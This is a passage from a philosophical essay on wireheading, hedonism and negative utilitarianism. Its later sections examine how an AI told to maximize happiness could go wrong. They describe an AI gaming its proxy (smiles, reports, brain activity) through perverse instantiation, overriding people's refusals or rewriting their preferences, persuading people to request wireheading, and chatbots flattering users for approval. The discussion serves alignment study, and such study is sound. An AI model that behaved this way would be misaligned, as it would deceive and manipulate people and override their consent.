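It is also unclear who could judge whether the change had gone well. Pearce describes people in euphoric mania as unable to see that anything is wrong, because everything feels utterly right. His blissful descendants would presumably approve of their own condition for the same reason, so their approval would prove little. He recognizes this problem, but argues that evolution may also have biased ordinary moods against lasting bliss, and that no mood is neutral. He is probably right, but some tests of judgment don't depend on how anyone feels. For example, researchers could check now whether very happy (hyperthymic) people notice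 mistakes in a calculation.

### Negative utilitarianism and hedonium

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, meaning he thinks that preventing suffering is all that matters morally. Classical utilitarians subtract suffering from pleasure and want the largest possible total. Both would welcome raising the range from between −10 and +10 to between +70 and +90. Pearce would value the change because it lifts the bottom of the range above zero, and a range from +1 to +21 would end suffering just as completely. A classical utilitarian would value the full 80-point increase and want more.

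That wish for more leads to hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. If only the total counts, it makes no difference who has the pleasure or what else goes on in their lives. Human bodies spend most of their energy on other things, such as digestion and movement. The same matter arranged differently would presumably yield far more pleasure, so leaving it in human form is a waste. A consistent classical utilitarian should then want to convert everything within reach, including a civilization that is already blissful. Pearce calls this a "utilitronium shockwave". In the interview with Joy, he says one advantage of negative utilitarianism is that it doesn't oblige a future superintelligence to start one.

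The advantage is smaller than it looks. Pearce says in the same interview that he is a *lexical* negative utilitarian, so he uses happiness to break the tie when two outcomes contain equal suffering. If nobody suffers in either a blissful civilization or a universe of hedonium, he must favour the hedonium because it contains more happiness. Pearce could reply that converting the civilization into hedonium would frighten people, and he counts even a twinge of disappointment as suffering. But a painless conversion without warning would frighten nobody. He could drop the tiebreaker, but then he would have no reason to prefer a blissful future to an empty one.

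The standard objection to Pearce's view is that it favors an empty world. If only suffering matters, painlessly ending all life would end suffering faster than genetic redesign. Pearce disclaims any such plan, though he thinks it would have been better if life as it has evolved had never existed. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson raises another objection, quoted in a reply by the Center for Reducing Suffering. He compares two outcomes. In one, everyone gets a century of pure bliss and then a pinprick. In the other, one person gets a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. With enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a negative utilitarian should choose the torture. Negative utilitarians can avoid this conclusion by denying that pinpricks can ever add up to torture, which is plausible but requires some account of which pains do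 add up.

Pearce reasonably worries that talking about negative utilitarianism distracts from his project. Much less suffering would be good on nearly every moral view, and one can argue for abolishing suffering without accepting negative utilitarianism.

### Cycles of euphoria and a floor of bliss

In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, tries to defend wireheading itself. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Stimulants and exercise bring the fast kind, opioids and hugs the slow kind, and philosophy, prayer and psychedelics the spiritual kind. Chasing fast or slow euphoria with drugs leads to tolerance and withdrawal. If engineers removed these effects, people might get stuck in whatever they happened to be doing, because fast euphoria reinforces it. Methamphetamine users sometimes repeat one pleasant task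 for tens of hours.

His solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens its own appeal and makes the next kind easier to reach. His imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, work energetically in the morning, explore strange and creative states in the afternoon, and relax blissfully at night.

This deals with getting stuck more directly than Pearce's plan does. But Leona's mood changes on a schedule rather than in response to events, as it would on Pearce's scale, so she can't tell from it when something has gone wrong. Gómez-Emilsson requires his wireheads to have an accurate picture of their surroundings, but he doesn't explain how their feelings would respond to it. His evidence is also thin. He analysed mood updates that hundreds of thousands of social network users chose from a list of 176 emotion words, and found that "blessed", "blissful" and "loved" predicted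 unusually long spells of good mood. So some good moods last, but his analysis didn't test whether they could be engineered into a cycle.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom treats safe wireheading as the worst case. Anyone who can find nothing better to do can at least live in perfect bliss, perhaps walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a parent at a first child's birth. For people who feel that this is cheating, Bostrom adds other goods. They could appreciate art with greatly improved minds, or enjoy their 162,330th cup of tea. If they want a chance of failure, they could play sports and climb mountains under self-imposed rules. If they want a purpose, they could keep a religious fast or honour a grandmother's last request, which no robot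 can do for them.

This removes the need to choose between bliss and other goods, which is what makes the experience machine and the wire so unattractive. People who believe in many goods have no reason to refuse bliss if they can keep the others as well. But Alexander doubts that all of the others would survive. If a computer could predict exactly how much everyone would lift after a year's training, weightlifting contests would have little point, and churchgoing might feel like doing taxes once a superintelligence had settled which religion is true. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the utopia is suspended and climbers can die. Someone would then have to decide whether to rescue a dying climber who changes her mind.

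### Would a happy society last?

The psychiatrist Bruce Charlton told Power that societies of driven people would probably overwhelm a society of perfectly happy ones. Pearce answered that happy people are harder to dominate, and that low-ranking rats given Prozac stop submitting to others. Charlton accepted that happy people can be driven, but thought a society willing to sacrifice some happiness for drive would still win. If wanting and liking are separable, he may be right, because the most competitive society could engineer the wanting without the liking. Gómez-Emilsson has a similar fear about what he calls "pure replicators", minds that put everything into surviving and copying themselves and don't care how they feel.

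Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, worry that new ways to stimulate the reward system might spread as pure information, such as a recipe for drug-producing yeast or a new setting for a brain implant, so police couldn't cut off the supply. Users might stop working, having children and looking after themselves. The danger would be greatest with a method that seems harmless at first, does its damage slowly and makes users want to share it. Turchin and Denkenberger think reward stimulation alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction, because people differ too much to all do the same thing at once, but it could contribute to a wider collapse.

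Most of Turchin and Denkenberger's evidence concerns drugs. In a 1976 experiment they cite, most of the monkeys with unlimited access to cocaine or amphetamines died within five days. That is some evidence about pleasure people can give themselves with a button or a dose, but much weaker evidence about people born cheerful. They also allow for "good wireheading", which would be pleasant but not too pleasant, and suggest that the pleasure should peak, so that people who go further feel worse and turn back.

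Pearce's plan needs some safeguard of this kind, because someone who can adjust her own mood has an obvious reason to keep it at +90 all day, which would eliminate the gradient. In one answer on HedWeb, Pearce says that biotechnology will let people choose their own upper and lower limits. In 2025 he predicted ever higher settings, asking who would rather be a hedonic billionaire than a hedonic trillionaire. In HedWeb's *Objections*, he responds to the fear that humanity will get stuck in an inferior paradise by saying that extra dopamine should widen people's interests, and that some people want to be stuck in paradise. But neither reply explains why anyone would leave the lower limit below the upper one. Gradients of bliss look stable only if people can't easily change their own settings. That favours genes fixed before birth, so parents would make the choice.

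### Does a higher set-point need a real object?

Yudkowsky objected to the pill because he thought full value needs a real achievement as well as joy in it. The people Pearce imagines still have real achievements. A scientist who makes a discovery at +88 has made the same discovery as one at +8, with the same colleagues and evidence.

Most of her joy is not about the discovery, though. She would have been at +80 on an ordinary afternoon, and the discovery added 8 points, just as it would have before the change. A strict follower of Yudkowsky could say that only the 8 points count and that the other 80 amount to wireheading. Even on that view, the scientist has lost nothing, unless the background bliss interferes with feelings that ought to hurt, such as grief.

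The strict view would also discount the happiness of naturally cheerful people, who did nothing to earn their temperament and whose good mood often isn't about anything in particular. Hardly anyone thinks that this makes their happiness worthless. If an inherited good mood makes a life better, it is hard to see why the same mood would be worthless if somebody had chosen the genes. People do seem to resist choosing their mood, though. In a poll for a BBC series, which Power reports, 72% said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy without side effects, although 81% wanted the government to put happiness before wealth. Some of those who would refuse may have been thinking of existing drugs.

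The case for raising the bottom of the range is even stronger, because agony is bad whether or not it is about anything real. The requirement that happiness be about something real is therefore barely an objection to abolishing suffering, and only a weak one to a higher set-point. It is a stronger objection to Pearce's longer-term hopes. In the 1995 manifesto he grants that the things people are happy about may have only derivative value. In 2025 he said that keeping one's values and relationships is "the homely story I tell a conservative audience", and that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired".

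## Overriding a refusal, and an AI told to maximize happiness

In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Jeff Kaufman (2012) asks whether someone who cares only about happiness could object to wireheading people who want to stay as they are. He imagines a society where wireheading works like retirement. People work for fifteen years to pay for their future care, plug in at 30 and spend the rest of their lives in bliss. A few people refuse. If only happiness counts, the decades of intense pleasure they would gain far outweigh the harm of forcing a wire on them and the distress of everyone the policy upsets. A government programme to wirehead people against their will might therefore be morally required.

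Hedonists usually defend consent indirectly, by arguing that people tend to know what will please them, that officials make mistakes, and that a state able to operate on anyone's brain will frighten everyone. These are good reasons not to give any real government this power. But Kaufman supposes that the device works and has already counted the upset it causes, so the only objection left is the refusal itself, which has no weight under hedonism.

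Kaufman finds forced wireheading repellent, so he considers preference utilitarianism, which says the best outcome is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. It usually agrees with hedonism. He prefers chocolate to candy, for example, because he expects to enjoy it more. But a small child may point at a hot coal and shout "Want! Want!", and nobody should give the child one. A fetus too young to want anything can still suffer later from its mother's drinking. To rule out forced wireheading, Kaufman also has to count only current preferences, because someone wireheaded by force might afterwards want very badly to stay that way. He ends undecided because neither theory fits all his intuitions, but hedonism comes closer, and he suspects that his intuitions may be wrong where it doesn't fit.

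The coal example is weaker than it looks, because the child doesn't know that the coal burns. If we count what she would want if she knew, her preference no longer conflicts with her happiness. The same correction doesn't justify overriding the holdouts, who already know that the wire would feel wonderful. The fetus is a harder case, since protecting it means counting preferences that don't exist yet, which seems to let us count the contented wirehead's preference again. It may help that the child will want a healthy brain whether or not her mother drinks, whereas the wirehead wants more current only because somebody switched it on.

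### Learning a fact and having a preference rewritten

A January 2010 exchange on the forum LessWrong concerned the same difference. In the post "Welcome to Heaven", a user named denisbider argued that a friendly AI, meaning a superintelligent one built to serve human interests, should use every available resource to create as many beings as possible and keep them all in permanent bliss. Exploring and creating would add nothing, because the AI could produce the enjoyment of them directly. The AI would override anyone who disliked the plan, but their dislike wouldn't last, since it could "simply modify your preferences". One reader pointed out that preference utilitarianism recommends much the same thing, because more preferences end up satisfied if an AI replaces a person who wants a great deal with one whose wishes are very easy to satisfy.

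The next day, Kaj Sotala's *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010) attacked a common defence of this step, which holds that people who refuse must be wrong about what they want because wireheads would be glad of the change. Wanting and liking are separate, so a wirehead's attitude depends on how the engineer wires her. She might crave the current, be indifferent to it, or enjoy it while wishing it would stop. Sotala then imagined an "anti-wirehead", altered to feel excruciating pain and to seek it compulsively whenever it lets up. She endorses her condition as firmly as any wirehead does, but hardly anyone would say that this makes the alteration acceptable.

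Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a pill that would make you obsessed with producing tiny titanium cubes. After taking it, you would beg not to go back to caring about your own happiness, but that is no reason to take the pill.

Both examples defeat the appeal to later approval. But they don't count against hedonism, because a hedonist thinks bliss is good and agony is bad whatever the person feeling them would choose.

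Sotala also drew a stronger conclusion, that people can be wrong about what they will like but never about what they want. Wei Dai, whose earlier comment had prompted the post, objected in the discussion under it. Dai had suggested that an AI might work out what people would prefer if they knew what wireheading felt like, and had not appealed to the wirehead's approval. Suppose you choose a red ice cream over a blue one because you like red. You would surely switch if an AI then told you that, knowing how they tasted, you would choose the blue one.

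Sotala agreed that he would, because the information served his existing preference for ice cream that tastes good. But someone who wants the best ice cream that isn't blue has no reason to switch, and Sotala thought the same of people who want a good life without a wire. Dai listed ways in which wants change. New evidence, working out what your beliefs imply and correcting an old mistake in reasoning are acceptable, but fresh mistakes and brain damage are not. Forgetting and deliberate modification depend on the case.

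Another commenter suggested asking whether a refusal rests on a false prediction, as when someone avoids sushi because she expects to find it disgusting, then tries it and loves it. Someone who refuses the wire correctly expects to love it, so trying it would correct nothing. This seems mostly right, but she might know that the wire would be wonderful without knowing how wonderful. Sotala doubted that learning this would change her mind, because remembering bliss is not the same as experiencing it.

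But she can only get this knowledge from the current, which may also create a craving. A fair trial would switch the current off, wait for the craving to pass and only then ask her to choose. If she chose the wire then, it would be reasonable to say she had learned something, but if she chose it only while the current ran, the current had probably changed what she wanted.

### The objection from rights

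A different response is that the person's reasons for refusing don't matter. One commenter under Sotala's post held that rewiring somebody's brain is acceptable only if they have given informed consent beforehand. By the same rule, the commenter would not forcibly unplug Dai from a wire Dai had chosen. Dai replied that the suggestion had never involved forcing people, and wondered whether the commenter was thinking of denisbider's position.

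A libertarian colleague of Kaufman's turned this into an attack on maximizing happiness in general. On this view, the numbers that economists call utilities only describe one person's choices, and their zero and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 100 would not change what that person chooses, but it would make their wishes count 100 times as much in any total, so there is no meaningful total to maximize. The colleague concluded that the only objective improvements are those that everyone involved accepts through voluntary exchange, and that anyone who forces happiness on other people is treating them as property.

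The point about numbers is a problem for people who add up preferences. It is less of a problem for hedonists, who add up feelings, because it is hard to believe that nobody can compare one person's torture with another's itch. The claim about ownership doesn't depend on that point. If people have a right to control their own brains, forced wireheading is wrong however much pleasure it brings. A hedonist will deny that there is any such basic right. Even if there is, it provides no argument against wireheading that everyone freely chooses, and little guidance about children.

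### How a happiness goal could go wrong

Alignment researchers worry that an AI could override people's refusals without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose developers give a very capable AI the goal of making people happy, and score its performance by something measurable, such as smiles or reports of happiness. The AI then looks for whatever raises that score most easily, including methods nobody thought of. Improving eight billion lives is slow and expensive, so it will probably pick another method, which will depend on what the developers measured.

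| What the AI maximizes | A cheap way to get it | Is anyone happy? |
|---|---|---|
| Smile-shaped objects | Microscopic smiley faces | No |
| Smiles on human faces | Facial muscles fixed in a grin | Not necessarily |
| People saying they are happy | People who can't stop saying it | Not necessarily |
| Activity in the brain's wanting system | A current that makes people crave more current | Perhaps not |
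| Pleasure felt by humans | Wireheading everyone | Yes |
| Pleasure felt by anything | Converting everything into hedonium | Yes, but no humans remain |

Only one of these outcomes leaves humanity blissfully wireheaded. It requires the developers to measure real pleasure and tie the goal to human beings, but leave out everything else people care about. A hedonist would object to the first three outcomes, and probably the fourth, as strongly as anyone.

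The best-known version of this dispute began in 2001, when Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, proposed that simple machines should learn to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that developers should then build what those machines learned into more powerful ones as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, so pictures of smiley faces wouldn't fool it.

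Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), answered that a machine can't learn from examples alone which concept its teacher has in mind. Suppose the AI is trained to distinguish photographs of smiles from photographs of frowns, cats and boats. "Human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these examples. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures measuring 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of examples still fits a vast number of those rules, and which one the AI learns depends on its own built-in tendencies. Yudkowsky also tells a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days.

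The huge number of possible rules is a weaker argument than it seems, because children face the same number and still learn what a smile is. A machine with similar tendencies might too. Yudkowsky's other argument is better because it doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding anything. Even if the AI identified human smiles perfectly, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. In 2004 Hibbard added that expressions of human agreement should correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then mass-produce something resembling programmers who agree.

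In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers never intended. In his examples, an AI told to make us smile paralyses our facial muscles, and one told to make us happy puts electrodes in our pleasure centres. Bostrom grants that the AI may know its makers meant something else. But its goal is to make us happy, not to do what they meant, so this knowledge doesn't change its behaviour. That answers Hibbard's protest, provided that developers can't simply give the AI the goal of doing what they mean.

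Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more optimistic about today's language models. He argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, because both come from the same text. But he accepts that measures become unreliable once people target them, as when teachers drill pupils for an exam instead of teaching the subject. Chatbots already have a mild form of this problem. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, they flatter people because training has taught them to do what earns a thumbs-up rather than what is good for the user.

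### How likely this outcome is

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with current methods to pursue strange goals unrelated to human happiness and kill everyone as a side effect, rather than wirehead humanity. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they consider an AI that keeps a few happy humans in a terrarium and call even that "a narrow and unlikely outcome", though they don't give a probability.

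They have two main reasons. Happy people are hardly ever the most efficient means to some other goal, so an AI would have to value people in particular. And if it did care about them slightly, its other preferences would probably distort the result. It might preserve humanity but first change people to suit its tastes. By this reasoning, developers whose AI left humanity wireheaded and blissful would have failed only narrowly, having already solved most of a very hard problem.

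Heylighen also thinks this kind of catastrophe is unlikely, but for nearly the opposite reason. He argues that language models have no drives of their own, and that no computer could work through all the possibilities involved in maximizing a single goal in the real world.

Someone could still aim for it deliberately, as denisbider wanted. *Happiness*, from the AI Safety Book textbook, discusses a less extreme idea, using AI to make people happier because they don't always choose what would make them happier. It also covers how hard it is to write a general measure of well-being for an AI to follow. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish, but in *Positive Alignment* they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize. They say people may authorize an AI to hold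 them to their own long-term goals, but nobody should set those goals for them.

### Why it matters how values combine

In his January 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by almost all human values could still lose nearly everything worth having if one were missing. An AI that shared every human value except the desire for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares still use the example but don't consider it a plausible forecast, because engineers who could give an AI every value except that one could almost certainly stop the AI until they had added that one too.

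Yudkowsky's conclusion does not follow from the complexity of value alone. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure (*h*) and real activity (*r*), such as friendship or research. Both matter, but their values could combine in several ways.

| Pleasure / activity | √(*h* × *r*) | √*h* + √*r* | *h* + 0.5*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 90 / 10 | 30 | 12.6 | 95 |
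| 50 / 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 75 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If value is the square root of *h* times *r*, each good is worthless without the other. Wireheading scores 0 and an even split scores 50. If value is *h* + 0.5*r*, every unit moved from activity to pleasure gains 1 and loses 0.5, so the AI would wirehead everyone even though it values both goods. If value is √*h* + √*r*, each good matters on its own, but each extra unit adds less. Wireheading then gets about 71% of the best possible score, a serious waste but not a disaster.

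The difference between adding and multiplying is sharper when pleasure is easier to produce. Suppose someone counts activity twice as heavily as pleasure, so that value is *h* + 2*r*. With 100 units, all activity scores 200 and all pleasure scores only 100. If a wire gets 100 times as much pleasure from each unit, all pleasure scores 10,000 and all activity still scores 200. By this rule, a person who was right to refuse a life of pure pleasure before the wire existed should now accept one. Under the multiplying rule, the wire multiplies every score by 10, so the even split is still best.

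Yudkowsky's idea that full value needs both a real achievement and somebody's joy in it is close to the multiplying rule. Taken strictly, that rule implies that the pleasure of a dying patient who can no longer do anything is worth nothing, which is very hard to believe. A rule on which each good counts for something by itself seems more plausible, but then the case against wireheading depends on how quickly extra pleasure loses its value. The philosopher Will MacAskill has proposed something similar for whole lives. On his "saturation view", as the interviewer Robert Wiblin summarizes it, variety is valuable in itself and copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. That counts against filling the universe with one perfect moment, but it might allow filling it with many different kinds of bliss.

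### Bad, unchosen or permanent

People who call a wireheaded humanity a failure may mean that it would be a bad way to live. They are right only if pleasure is not the only good and the other goods are worth more than the extra pleasure. A hedonist rejects the first claim and will say that wireheading is the best thing that ever happened to human beings. A hedonist who wants the largest possible total of pleasure would object only that hedonium would produce more.

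Others object that nobody chose to be wireheaded. That would be a reason to complain even if the result were good, just as a patient can complain about a successful operation that she refused. The hedonist replies that consent is useful because people usually know what will make them happy, and that it stops being useful once an AI knows better. The hedonist can add that nobody chose their natural hedonic set-point either. But the argument about consent would also justify Kaufman's government programme, and many people will take that as a reason to reject hedonism. The objection doesn't apply if everyone freely asks for the wire, though an AI that wanted them to ask could probably persuade them.

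The third complaint is that the wireheading could not be undone. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. A catastrophe can meet that definition without killing anyone. Permanently wireheaded people would not want to stop, and before long there might be nobody who knew how to stop them.

A hedonist can answer that a perfect state needs no exit, and that every year of delay leaves people in avoidable pain. But a hedonist who might be wrong should still want to wait. If the future lasts a million years, taking a century to make sure loses only 0.01% of it, even if that century is worth nothing. Waiting is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a permanent mistake that makes the rest worthless. The loss would be greater if the century contained more suffering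 than happiness. Even someone completely sure of hedonism has a reason to wait, because the AI might have mistaken craving for pleasure, and people who craved the current without enjoying it would not ask anyone to turn it off.

The same reasoning counts against permanently banning wireheading. Grey and Segerie also list the risk of value lock-in, in which AI freezes today's moral views before people have had time to improve on them. If the hedonists are right, a ban that nobody could ever lift would lock in a mistaken moral view.
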